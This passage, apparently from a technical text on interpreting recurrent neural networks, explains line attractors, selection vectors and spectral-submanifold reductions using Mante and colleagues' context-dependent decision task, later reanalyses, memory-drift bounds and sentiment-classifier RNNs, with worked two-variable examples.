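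If the input changes at every step, so does the map. Sussillo and Barak suggested extending their method to such periods. One can find the fixed points for each momentary input, but the state may never get near them. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) describes a favourable case, an image classifier called the Continuous Thought Machine. Its fixed point moves at every step, and the state follows about one update behind. The state can keep up because the fixed point attracts it very strongly. The largest eigenvalue there typically has a magnitude of 0.15, so most of any displacement soon disappears. A network that accumulates evidence needs an eigenvalue close to 1, and along that direction its state would lag far behind a moving fixed point.

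## A network that chooses which evidence to integrate

A network that accumulates evidence has to keep a running total, and often has to leave some of the evidence out of it. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained a network to do both and analysed it by searching for its fixed points. They found a simple rule for how much each piece of evidence contributes to the total. The rule approximates their network well, but later work has shown that networks that perform equally well can apply it in quite different ways.

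### The task, and two monkeys that learned it

A screen shows a cloud of moving dots, some red and some green. A cue tells the subject whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour. The subject answers by choosing one of two targets. The two features vary independently, so the same dots can require opposite answers under the two cues.

Both kinds of evidence are noisy, so adding up either kind over time gives a more reliable answer. Suppose the evidence at each moment is a random number with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The sign of a single number is right only 54% of the time. The sum of 100 of them has mean 10 and standard deviation 10, so its sign is right 84% of the time.

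Mante and colleagues trained two macaques on this task, showing the dots for 0.75 seconds. In more than 280,000 trials, the monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant feature and only weakly on the other. During the trials, the researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 mixed signals from small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. They recorded most of these in separate sessions and combined the averages into one trajectory for each type of trial.

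The recordings did not fit the common hypothesis that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches this area. Strong irrelevant motion pushed the neural state further along the "motion" direction than medium-strength relevant motion did, yet it had almost no effect on choices, while the medium relevant motion had a large one. The direction in which motion pushed the state and the direction that encoded the upcoming choice were both much the same under the two cues, so a change in one of them could not explain the difference.

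In the second monkey, however, colour evidence produced activity that closely resembled the activity for a choice, so colour may still have been filtered out early. Another group later reanalysed the recordings and reported that irrelevant evidence was largely suppressed by the end of the stimulus, but the two groups then issued a joint statement upholding the original conclusion.

### The trained network

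Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the network in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* and report that it has 100 units. Every unit receives input from all the others and from four outside sources. Two of these carry the motion and colour evidence, as random numbers drawn at each step around a mean that stays fixed during the trial. The other two carry the cue, with one set to 1 and the other to 0. The output is a weighted sum of all the units.

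Mante and colleagues started from random weights and trained the network by backpropagation. At the end of each trial, the output had to be +1 if the relevant evidence favoured the first choice and −1 if it favoured the second. The training did not specify how to ignore the irrelevant feature. The cue can't weaken the irrelevant input before it reaches the network, so that evidence always enters at full strength. In a test of 14,400 trials, the trained network's choices followed the relevant evidence, and the irrelevant evidence had no effect on them.

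To find out how, the researchers switched the evidence off, left the cue on and searched for fixed points. Under each cue they found many, arranged roughly in a line. The two at the ends were stable and gave outputs of +1 and −1. When they displaced the state from any point in between, it hardly moved afterwards if the displacement was along the line, and quickly returned to the line if it was in any other direction. This arrangement is called a line attractor, and the state's position along it can store accumulated evidence. The motion cue and the colour cue produced lines in different parts of the state space.

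Next they placed the network at one of these points and gave it a one-millisecond pulse of evidence. A motion pulse at first moved the state about equally far along the line under both cues. As the state then returned to the line, it moved further in the same direction under the motion cue, but slid back to roughly where it had started under the colour cue. The irrelevant evidence had entered the network, but the recurrent connections then reversed its effect.

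### Where a pulse ends up

Linearisation explains this behaviour. Let r be the displacement from a fixed point on the line, and let ρ be the direction of the line. For small displacements, r(t+1) = M r(t), where M is the Jacobian. States on the line don't move, so Mρ = ρ, and ρ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. (Mante and colleagues work in continuous time, where the corresponding eigenvalue is 0.) The other eigenvectors, v₁, v₂ and so on, have eigenvalues of magnitude below 1.

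A pulse displaces the state by some vector i. Split it into eigenvectors, as in the formula for a linear region:

i = kρ + k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + …

Every term except the first dies away, so the pulse finally moves the state by k along the line.

We can find k using the vector s that satisfies s·ρ = 1 and s·v = 0 for every other eigenvector v. (The dot product s·i multiplies matching entries and adds the results.) Applying s to the split form of i removes every term but the first and leaves s·i = k. This s, the selection vector, is also the left eigenvector of M for the eigenvalue 1, which means that sᵀM = sᵀ, where sᵀ is s written as a row. Therefore s·r stays the same at every step while the state settles. H. S. Seung used the same reasoning in 1996 for the circuit that holds the eyes still. Mante and colleagues added that a cue can change s.

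Two variables are enough to see how that works. Let the line be the horizontal axis, ρ = (1, 0), and let the cue choose between two matrices:

Motion cue: M = [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]], with s = (1, 1)

Colour cue: M = [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]], with s = (1, 0)

The inner brackets are the rows. Under the motion cue, half of the second variable is added to the first at every step, and under the colour cue none is. Let a motion pulse be (0, 1) and a colour pulse be (1, −1) under either cue.

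| Step | Motion pulse, motion cue | Motion pulse, colour cue | Colour pulse, motion cue | Colour pulse, colour cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0, 0.25) | (0.25, −0.25) | (1, −0.25) |
| 3 | (0.875, 0.125) | (0, 0.125) | (0.125, −0.125) | (1, −0.125) |
| End | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
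| s·i | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This small system solves the task. Under the motion cue, the motion pulse starts perpendicular to the line and ends up one unit along it, while the colour pulse starts with one unit along the line and ends up with none. So the angle between a pulse and the line is a poor guide to how much the pulse will affect the outcome.

It would be a good guide if M were symmetric, like the weights of a Hopfield network, because s and ρ would then be the same vector. Training does not require M to be symmetric, so s and ρ can point in quite different directions. The condition s·ρ = 1 makes s longer as the angle between them grows. At 45 degrees, as in the motion context above, s has length 1.41, so a pulse of length 1 along s moves the state by 1.41 along the line.

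After several pulses, the final position is the starting position plus the sum of s·i over all the pulses, which is a closed-form solution for the linear approximation. In the trained network, Mante and colleagues found that s pointed towards the relevant input and was perpendicular to the irrelevant one at every fixed point along both lines. The linear formulas also predicted the full network's responses to pulses well. So for small pulses near the line, the network's algorithm is to add up s·i and output the sign of the total.

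The cue changes M without changing the weights. For the simple update h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + U x(t)), the Jacobian is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of each unit's tanh. A constant cue input changes D by shifting the fixed points, which moves some units onto the steep part of the curve, where they pass signals on, and others onto the flat part, where they barely do. In a larger version of the two-variable system, a third unit could carry the signal from the second variable to the first, and the colour cue could block it by pushing that unit onto the flat part.

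### Three ways to make the cue matter

A pulse counts for more when it is relevant if s·i is larger then. This could be because s changes, as in Mante's account, or because i does. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, separate the two with a line of algebra. Write Δ for the relevant value minus the irrelevant one, and a bar for the average of the two. Then

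Δ(s·i) = Δs·ī + s̄·Δi.

The first term is the contribution from the change in the selection vector. They split the second according to whether the input changes parallel to the line, which they call direct input modulation, or perpendicular to it, which is indirect. Each network that does the task gets some percentage of its Δ(s·i) from each of the three components. (This assumes that the line points the same way in both contexts. If it turns, there is a fourth component.)

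The two-variable system can show each component separately. The last column of the table gives the position along the line after a relevant pulse minus the position after an irrelevant one, at steps 0 to 3.

| What changes | s, relevant / irrelevant | i, relevant / irrelevant | Difference along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (1, 1) / (1, 0) | (0, 1) / (0, 1) | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |
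| Input, indirectly | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | (0, 1) / (0, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |
| Input, directly | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | (1, 0) / (0, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

All three differences end at 1. If the network has time to settle before it answers, it makes the same choices in all three cases, so those choices cannot be used to tell the cases apart.

Mante's original analysis couldn't have found a change in the input because it described the network by the total input each unit receives before the tanh. In these coordinates, an evidence pulse always has the same i, so s has to account for the whole effect of the cue. If the network is described by its units' outputs, h, the pulse first passes through the tanh slopes in D, which depend on the cue, so i can change too. Both descriptions are correct and predict the same outputs. But whether the cue appears to change the recurrent dynamics or the input depends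 partly on the coordinates, and only the output coordinates allow all three components.

Pagan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in output coordinates. They trained 1,000 networks of 100 tanh units, each from a different random start, and all learned the task with high accuracy. Most relied mainly on changes in the selection vector. On its own, this result would support Mante's mechanism quite strongly, since so many independent training runs converged on similar solutions.

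However, they also built networks with any mixture of the three components. They took a trained network and computed its fixed points, selection vectors and tanh slopes under each cue. They did this with the evidence switched off, so none of these quantities depends on the weights that bring the evidence in, and they could replace those weights without changing the rest of the network. Each component is a dot product between the evidence weights and a vector that they had already computed. To build a network that only changes its selection vector, for example, they made that component as large as possible while keeping the other two components and the effect of irrelevant pulses at zero. These three constraints are linear equations in 100 weights, so they are easy to satisfy.

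The resulting networks made choices like those of the trained ones, and their average trajectories resembled the recordings from the monkeys wherever the networks fell in the range. The resemblance between Mante's network and the monkeys is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism. The results also imply that training finds only part of the space of good solutions, so even a very large sample of trained networks can misrepresent what is possible.

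In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) reached a similar conclusion from the monkey data. They fitted linear models to the recordings and found two that performed equally well. The recurrent dynamics changed with the context in one model, and the inputs changed subtly in the other.

### What seven rats add

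Narrowing the possibilities requires seeing what happens soon after a pulse, because a direct change of input makes a difference at once, while the other two in the table above take time. The monkeys saw a continuous stream of dots, which makes the effect of a single moment hard to isolate, so Pagan and colleagues designed a new task for rats using separate sounds.

In each trial, the rat heard about 52 short tones at random times over 1.3 seconds. Each tone came from the left or the right and was low or high. In one context, the rat had to turn to the side with more tones. In the other, it had to turn right if there were more high tones and left if there were more low ones. Most rats took two to five months to learn this. The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons from seven rats. They recorded from the frontal orienting fields (a rough counterpart of the monkeys' frontal eye field) in five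 of the rats and from another frontal area in the other two.

They first checked the assumptions. While the tones were playing, choice-related activity moved along a nearly straight line, which accounted for 73% of its variance. The lines for the two contexts were almost parallel, differing by an average of 1.6 degrees. They then estimated how far a single tone moved the neural state along this line when the tone was relevant and when it was irrelevant, and measured how quickly the two responses separated.

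The answer varied widely. In some cases the difference appeared almost immediately, and in others it built up gradually. A single rat could use a fast mechanism for location and a slow one for pitch. Nobody would have expected this from the thousand trained networks, which clustered near the slow end.

The theory also predicts that if the difference between relevant and irrelevant tones takes time to develop, tones just before the decision should show less of it in a rat's choices than earlier tones. If the difference is immediate, early and late tones should show it equally. Testing this requires sorting the tones by when they occurred, because a rat's overall score doesn't separate early tones from late ones. Across the seven rats and two features, the neural and behavioural measures were correlated as predicted (r = −0.73, with the minus sign expected from how the two slopes are defined).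 The two measures came from different halves of the tone sequence, so the same tones could not produce a spurious match.

This is good evidence for the framework, since two very different measurements agree. But there are only 14 data points from seven animals, and with either feature alone the correlation is not significant at the usual threshold. The number of neurons recorded also varied widely, with 2,047 from one rat and 54 from another.

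Even a perfect measurement of this kind could not distinguish a changed selection vector from an indirect change of input, because both give exactly the same sequence in the table. Pagan and colleagues could not tell them apart in the rats either. To do so, they would need to estimate s itself in each context, which they think might be possible with simultaneous recordings from many more neurons. A very fast recurrent effect could also look like a direct change of input. In an artificial network, anyone with the weights can avoid these problems by computing s and i.

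### What the rule leaves out

The product s·i gives the final effect of a pulse but not the path the state takes. In the two-variable system, a colour pulse under the motion cue moves the state a full unit along the line before this displacement fades. If the network had to answer immediately, it would count the irrelevant evidence in full.

During a real trial the evidence never pauses, so the state never quite settles. Suppose a motion input of (0, 0.1) arrives at every step under the motion cue. The second variable levels off at 0.2 and the first grows by 0.1 per step, so the state travels parallel to the line without touching it. Mante's network does the same, at a distance proportional to the strength of the evidence. With strong evidence it may be far enough away for the nonlinear terms to matter. Marraffa and colleagues found that when the evidence is on, the network has two stable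 states with an unstable one between them, which is a different picture from a line of resting states. (They reduce the network to an equation in one variable, which the next section covers.)

The rule also doesn't describe commitment to a decision. A sum of s·i can grow without limit, while the network's line has two ends, where the state stops and further evidence has little effect. The linear formula can't predict when the state will reach an end. In the monkeys, the motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared, which suggests that the brain weakens its inputs once it has decided. Mante's network showed no such fading. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) found that activity first moves along a straight line as evidence accumulates, then rotates. Pagan's analysis deliberately covers only the straight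 part.

Stored evidence also drifts, slowly shrinking or growing as in the linear integrator, because the eigenvalue along a trained network's line is rarely exactly 1. With one-millisecond steps, an eigenvalue of 0.999 would shrink the effect of a pulse to 47% of its original size over a 750-millisecond trial, and an eigenvalue of 1.001 would more than double it.

Mante and colleagues trained two variants with much stronger drift. One had to build up towards a particular choice over time, as if under time pressure, and it developed a single stable state with a trail of slow points leading to it. They trained the other only on strong evidence and without internal noise, so the task required little accumulation. It developed a saddle between two stable states instead of a line attractor. Both still selected the relevant input with a selection vector that depended on the cue. The selection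 rule is therefore more general than the line attractor, which matters mainly for weighing early and late evidence equally.

Finally, these analyses concentrate on the few directions that vary most with the task, and the remaining activity may matter more than its size suggests. For example, under the motion cue in the two-variable system, a disturbance perpendicular to the line affects the final position as much as an equal one along it. In the rats, the main activity that changed over time regardless of the choice was at 89.7 degrees to the line, so it hardly appears in a direct reading of the line. It may still have an effect later, depending on its angle to the selection vector, s.

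Some recent evidence suggests that such hidden influence is real. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, cite recordings from the premotor cortex during a memory task, in which directions with little activity had a disproportionate influence on behaviour. To look for an explanation, they studied linear networks that had to recall a number after a delay. Networks optimised for small weights kept the number in a single persistent direction, much like a line attractor. Networks optimised for low activity passed it through a chain of directions, and the most active directions were no longer the ones that most affected the output. The task involves no cue or competing evidence, so the results don't show that networks like Mante's work this way. But they do give a reason to test a network's low-activity directions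 by disturbing them, instead of assuming that they are noise.

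## The same decision network reduced to an equation in one variable

Mante and colleagues described their network with many small linear approximations along a line. Marraffa and colleagues, including Mante, replaced these approximations with a single nonlinear equation in one variable. The equation reproduces the trajectories of the 100-unit network to within a few percent, and it led them to a different explanation of how the network decides.

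### A curve that the state never leaves

The method relies on a spectral submanifold. This is the smoothest curve or surface that starts along chosen eigenvectors of a fixed point and that the dynamics never leave. George Haller and Sten Ponsioen introduced the idea for mechanical vibrations in *Nonlinear normal modes and spectral submanifolds* (2016). Two variables are enough to show what the definition means:

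x′ = −0.3x

y′ = −y + x²

The fixed point is (0, 0). Near it, x shrinks at a rate of 0.3 and y at a rate of 1, so x is the slow direction. A state on the x-axis has y′ = x² and immediately leaves the axis, so we try y = cx² as the curve instead. A state that stays on this curve must have y′ = 2cx·x′ = −0.6cx², while the second equation gives y′ = (1 − c)x². The two are equal if c = 2.5.

The height above the curve, d = y − 2.5x², follows d′ = −d. After 5 units of time, less than 1% of d is left, but x is still at 22% of its starting value. From then on, y is almost exactly 2.5x², so the equation x′ = −0.3x is enough to describe the whole system.

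For any number C, a state that starts on the curve y = 2.5x² + C|x|^(10/3) stays on it. These curves are all tangent to the x-axis at x = 0, but their fourth derivative becomes infinite there unless C = 0. The smoothest curve is therefore y = 2.5x².

If we change the slow eigenvalue from −0.3 to −0.5, the two expressions for y′ agree only if −c = 1 − c, which is impossible. The fast eigenvalue, −1, is now exactly twice the slow one, which is called a resonance. The theory also requires that there be no resonances between the chosen eigenvalues and the rest.

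The motion along the curve is linear here, but it can also be nonlinear, which matters for a network with two possible decisions. *Data-Driven Modeling and Prediction of Non-Linearizable Dynamics via Spectral Submanifolds* (Cenedese, Axås and colleagues, 2022) explains that no continuous, reversible change of coordinates can turn a system with several isolated fixed points into a linear one. A nonlinear equation on a curve can have any number of fixed points.

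### From 100 units to one equation

Marraffa and colleagues first removed the noise, held the inputs constant, solved for a fixed point and computed its eigenvalues. Without evidence, they found a stable fixed point with one eigenvalue much closer to zero than the others. With evidence, the fixed point was unstable, with a single positive eigenvalue well separated from the rest. In both cases, the network's state should move along one curve once the faster parts of the motion have died away.

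They located the curve with SSMLearn, a program by Cenedese and colleagues that works from simulated trajectories. It measures the state's position along the chosen eigenvector, η, and fits the rest of the state as a polynomial in η. It then fits a second polynomial for the speed along the curve:

dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + a₃η³ + a₄η⁴ + a₅η⁵

Here η is zero at the fixed point. For one setting of the inputs, these five coefficients replace 10,000 recurrent weights. Recovering all 100 units from η takes a few hundred more coefficients to describe the shape of the curve. The paper plots the right-hand side of the equation but doesn't print the coefficients.

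The last step tests the equation on trajectories that the fit did not use. The researchers ran the full network until the fast transients had decayed, started the equation from there and compared the resulting trajectories. With evidence on, the average trajectory error was about 0.03 on a normalised scale, and the real trajectories lay about 0.007 from the fitted curve. With evidence off, both values were about 0.05. This is good accuracy for one variable, and the small errors don't change the decision because the reduced runs also end at the right fixed points.

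### A boundary that moves with the evidence

Before the evidence arrives, the network's state is near a stable fixed point close to zero, which it approaches slowly along the curve. Marraffa and colleagues argue that this slow approach looked like a line of resting states in the original analysis. Stable points for the two choices already exist, but the state doesn't go near them. Once the evidence arrives, the state leaves the middle and moves to one of these two points. An unstable point on the curve separates their basins, and its position depends on the evidence.

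An equation with invented coefficients can show how this works. Let m be the strength of the relevant evidence, and let

η′ = m − η(η² − 0.25)(η² − 1).

With m = 0, there are stable points at −1, 0 and 1 and unstable points at −0.5 and 0.5, so a run that starts at 0 stays there. As m increases, the middle stable point and the unstable point to its right move towards each other until they merge and disappear at m = 0.044. At m = 0.06, the remaining fixed points are −0.95 (stable), −0.64 (unstable) and 1.03 (stable). Zero is now to the right of the unstable point, so a run from 0 ends at 1.03. At m = −0.06, the fixed points are mirrored, and a run from 0 ends at −1.03.

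In the real network, the relevant evidence under the cue studied is an input called s₂, which was varied from −0.15 to 0.15. Between about −0.015 and 0.020, a stable and an unstable point appear or disappear together four times. Outside this range there are two stable points with one unstable point between them. The weakest evidence in the training set, ±0.009, falls inside the range, so this simple arrangement may not hold on the hardest trials. In the invented equation, for example, m = 0.02 only moves the state to 0.08, and the network never chooses.

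Marraffa and colleagues also fitted equations that include one of the inputs as an extra variable. In one, they gradually replaced one cue with the other while the two kinds of evidence favoured opposite choices. A run that started near zero switched its choice when the cues were equally strong. In another, they varied the irrelevant evidence between −0.036 and 0.036, and the motion along the curve barely changed. So the one-variable description reproduces the selection of evidence as well as the final choice. Eisenmann and colleagues also found the same arrangement, two stable choices with a saddle between them, in their 15-unit decision network.

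### An input that points the wrong way

In Mante's account, the network adds up s·i, the product of the selection vector and each pulse of evidence. Marraffa and colleagues instead treat the average evidence as a setting that determines where the unstable point is. The decision then depends on which side of that point the state starts on. In their main example, s₂ = 0.036, the input projected onto the curve points towards the wrong choice, yet the network chooses correctly because its state starts in the right basin. They conclude that the direction of the input doesn't by itself determine the decision.

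That sentence is compatible with a line attractor. In the two-variable system from the previous section, the selection vector under the motion cue is (1, 1). A pulse of (1, −2) first moves the state one unit forwards along the line. The state then passes through (0, −1) and (−0.5, −0.5) and ends at (−1, 0), one unit backwards, which matches s·i = −1. Pagan and colleagues make the same point with an input of (1, 0.8). They choose s so that this input always moves the state by 0.2 along the line, whether the line is almost parallel or almost perpendicular to the input.

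Marraffa and colleagues define η by an ordinary perpendicular projection, which differs from s·i. If the arrow in their figure uses this projection, it could point the wrong way even if the selection vector predicts the right choice. They don't give s·i for this case, so the example counts against predicting the decision from the input's direction, but not against Mante's rule.

The two accounts are also mathematically closer than they sound. In the invented equation, the term m both pushes the state and moves the unstable point. Near zero, where the higher powers of η are tiny, the equation is approximately η′ = m − 0.25η. This is a leaky integrator, which adds up evidence while slowly forgetting it. If the evidence fluctuates during a trial, as it does in Mante's task, the unstable point moves with it, and the outcome depends on what the state has accumulated so far. The moving boundary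 is a clear explanation when the evidence is constant, but explaining decisions from noisy evidence still requires the integration.

After a pulse, a true line attractor would hold the new position indefinitely, whereas a single stable point would gradually pull the state back to the middle. The two therefore differ over long delays, though the difference may be too small to notice during a short trial.

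### What is wrong with slow points

Marraffa and colleagues make three general criticisms of searching for slow points. One is that researchers choose the speed threshold subjectively. That is true, and the thresholds in the studies discussed earlier range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁵. But fitting a manifold also requires researchers to choose its dimension, the order of each polynomial and the moment when the transients are over. The paper uses orders from two to nine for different purposes. These choices are easier to check than a speed threshold, because a bad one produces a large error on new trajectories.

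They also object that a linear approximation is valid around a fixed point but not around a slow point. This is too strong, since Sussillo and Barak showed that the approximation works within a certain range of distances from a slow point. It eventually fails because the drift accumulates, but a trial may end before then.

Their third and most serious criticism is that a linear approximation, even around a true fixed point, can't describe a region with several isolated fixed points or cycles, or the transitions between them. Sussillo and Barak's patchwork of local approximations is a possible response, but it lost a lot of precision and is less readable than a single curve with three fixed points. The polynomial is clearly better for explaining how the network commits to a choice.

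Mante's team also searched for fixed points with the evidence off, so they would have missed this change in the dynamics whatever threshold they chose. Repeating the search with constant evidence would have revealed the same fixed points that Marraffa and colleagues found. The new picture therefore comes as much from studying the network with the evidence on as from their method.

### How close this comes to a closed-form solution

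The fifth-order equation is explicit and very short, but it gives the rate of change of η, not its value at a chosen time, so it is a reduced equation.

With constant inputs, though, it comes surprisingly close to a closed-form solution. An equation in one variable can be rearranged to give the time it takes to get from one state to another. For the invented equation with m = 0, the result is

t = −4 ln|η| + (8/3) ln|η² − 0.25| − (2/3) ln|η² − 1| + constant.

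Getting from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore takes 3.5 units of time, which we can calculate without running the network. Because the coefficients here are simple, we can also turn the formula into a quartic equation for η², which has an exact solution. With fitted coefficients, the multipliers in front of the logarithms would be less simple, and we would normally have to solve for η numerically.

This only applies to the fitted equation, and only while the inputs stay the same. If the inputs change from moment to moment, we have to integrate the equation step by step. The formula also can't give the network's state before it reaches the curve. And no single fitted equation covers the whole range of s₂, because the unstable point that anchors the curve disappears partway through. Marraffa and colleagues combine theorems on the persistence of such curves with numerically computed eigenvalues to argue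 that a slow curve still exists throughout the range, but they need separate polynomials for the motion along it.

For the period before the evidence arrives, they treat the network's internal noise as a small disturbance and discard any draw more than three standard deviations from zero. The stable fixed point then becomes a moving point, and the curve moves with it. A first-order correction is enough to predict the moving point well. They do not work through the case that matters most for the task, where the evidence itself is noisy and the network has to accumulate it.

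One could calculate the polynomial from the network's equations instead of fitting it. Bhaskaran, Jain and Li (2026), in *Nonlinear Model Reduction of Complex Networks via Spectral Submanifolds*, used this method to reduce models of an epidemic spreading among 200 nodes to one variable. A second-order polynomial underestimated how far the infection would spread. A tenth-order polynomial matched the full model almost exactly in two kinds of network, but networks dominated by a few highly connected nodes needed order 15 to 20. When a run started away from the curve, adding a second variable improved the prediction of its early motion.

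Calculated polynomials can fail too. The fifth-order series for tanh, x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15, gives 3.6 at x = 2, while tanh(2) is 0.96. Adding more terms doesn't help, because the series converges only for x between about −1.57 and 1.57. Kaszás and Haller (2025), in *Globalizing manifold-based reduced models for equations and data*, show the same problem in a simulated fluid with 576 variables. Their sixteenth-order series broke down before reaching a nearby unstable fixed point, although the true curve continues to it. They reached the point by using ratios of polynomials instead. A polynomial fitted to trajectories doesn't have this limit, but it may be wrong in places those trajectories never visited.

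### An oscillator and a ring

Marraffa and colleagues applied the method to two other networks. One has 100 units and produces a sine wave whose frequency depends on its input. They reduced it to two variables and found a stable cycle that attracts the surrounding states. For an input that should produce 1.9 Hz, the reduced cycle runs at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz. The trajectory error was about 0.5, far worse than for the decision network, probably because a tiny difference in frequency gradually puts two waves out of step. This drift makes the error a poor measure of a model that gets the frequency right. Unlike linearisation at the centre of the cycle, the reduced equation also explains why the wave stops growing.

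The other network has 256 units and must remember an angle. Earlier work had described its memory as a ring attractor, a circle of resting states, one for each angle. The reduced equations, again in two variables, show a closed loop with only two fixed points, one stable and one unstable. The state moves onto the loop about 100 times as fast as it moves along the loop toward the stable point. The network can therefore hold an angle for a while, but after a long enough delay almost every angle would end up at the same point.

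### How long an imperfect memory lasts

A network can do its task with such a memory as long as the drift is slow enough. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, work out how slow. A continuous attractor is a line, ring or surface made entirely of fixed points that draws in nearby states. Almost any small change in the weights destroys it, as in their example of two ReLU units, written here with an adjustable weight w:

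x₁′ = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w x₂)

x₂′ = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w x₁)

With w = 1, every state on the segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a fixed point, so the difference D = x₁ − x₂ can store any number from −1 to 1. For other values of w close to 1, D′ = −(1 − w)D while both units are on. At w = 0.99, D shrinks by about 1% per unit of time, and only one fixed point is left. At w = 1.01, D grows until the state reaches one of the two ends. The long-run behaviour differs in the three cases, but D hardly changes over a short delay in any of them.

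Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to show that this is typical. If a smooth continuous attractor of finite extent draws in nearby states strongly enough, a small change in the dynamics leaves a slow manifold of the same shape close to where the attractor was. The average error of a stored value after time t is then at most t times the highest speed on the manifold. For w = 0.99, D moves no faster than 0.01, so its error after 10 units of time is at most 0.1, and the largest actual error is 0.095. After 100 units, the bound is 1 and the largest error is 0.63. After 1,000 units, the bound is 10, which is too large to constrain the error of a number between −1 and 1.

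This gives slow-point analysis a better threshold than an arbitrary one. If a task lasts 100 time units and an error of 0.05 is acceptable, a top speed of 0.0005 is slow enough.

To test this, Ságodi and colleagues trained networks of five designs and three sizes, ten of each, to remember a direction or to keep track of a changing one. The networks that did well generally had a ring-shaped slow manifold, usually with several separate fixed points on it. After 256 steps, the length of the training trials, their memory errors were within the bound. Over much longer times, the error depended mostly on the number of fixed points. With N evenly spaced stable points, a stored angle eventually moves by 90/N degrees on average, or about 11 degrees for eight points. With a single stable point, as in Marraffa's ring, the average is 90 degrees, which is no better than guessing. Two networks can therefore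 score the same on trials of the training length but differ greatly in how accurately they remember over longer times.

These networks were trained with noise added to their hidden states, which favours manifolds that pull the state back strongly. The search also started from simulated runs and could misidentify a temporary slow stretch as a lasting manifold if the fast and slow rates were too similar. Ságodi and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of memory, such as memory based on oscillations, may need a nonlinear readout, which their networks lacked.

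More recent work compares network designs by their top speed. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports top speeds of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ in networks that scale each unit's activity by that of the others, so the drift over 100 units of time is at most 0.1 to 0.01. The result held across different random starts and network sizes, but it describes a memory held during a delay without input. Inputs also move a network that is still receiving evidence, and the bound on drift doesn't cover that motion.

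## A sentiment classifier and the error of linear approximation

The networks in the last two sections received simple artificial inputs. In 2019, recurrent networks were still a common choice for classifying written reviews. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) analysed how several such networks tell positive reviews from negative ones. They again found a line attractor, which the networks used to weigh positive words against negative ones. But the linear approximation behind this account classified reviews much worse than the network it replaced.

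### Four architectures and three sets of reviews

The training data were 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Each network processed a text one word at a time and classified it after the last word.

One of the four architectures was the standard recurrent network, and the other three were gated: the LSTM (long short-term memory), the GRU (gated recurrent unit) and the update-gate network. A gated network computes multipliers between 0 and 1, called gates, from its current input and hidden state. A gate near 1 keeps a unit's old value almost unchanged, which helps the network hold information for many steps, while a gate near 0 lets a new value replace it.

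The table gives the test accuracies. The bag-of-words classifier is a much simpler method that gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order.

| Dataset | Bag of words | Standard | Update-gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

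The best network beats the bag-of-words model by about 2.5 points on Yelp and half a point on the Stanford sentences, and no network beats it on IMDB. Adding up word weights is therefore enough to get most of the accuracy, but that doesn't prove that the networks work that way.

### Counting words along a line

The main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp. Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its hidden state, whereas before training the activity had spread over many more. Maheswaranathan and colleagues then searched for fixed points with the input set to zero and found about 500 slow points, close to a single curve that ran in the direction of the readout. When they started the network from random states it had visited during the test and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps.

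To store a count, the network's state also has to keep its position along the curve. The slowest direction at each point had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by its end the slowest direction retains e^(−175/1000), or 84%, of a displacement caused by the first word, while the next two retain about 17%.

As in Mante's network, the product s·i gives the part of a word's push that remains on the line. The researchers calculated it for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, sorted by their weights in the bag-of-words classifier. Positive and negative words gave large values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. They saw the same arrangement in nearly all combinations of architecture and dataset. (The standard network trained on Yelp was an exception, with an unstable oscillation.)

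This is good evidence that the networks keep a running count, because the memory, the effects of the words and the readout all fit together. As a stricter test, the researchers predicted the LSTM's hidden state from the linearisation at the nearest slow point. The error for one step from the true state was about 10% of the length of the state vector. Over many steps the predicted and true trajectories diverged.

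They report that the linearised LSTM was "much worse" at classifying reviews but give no figure. A linear model that they trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the original LSTM. A linear model can therefore do most of the task, so the linearised LSTM's poor result must come from errors in approximating this particular network.

### What "not" does to the next word

In a linear network the effects of words simply add up, so "not" would move the state by the same amount before "good" as before "bad". A linear network therefore can't handle negation, which requires "not" to lower the score before "good" and raise it before "bad".

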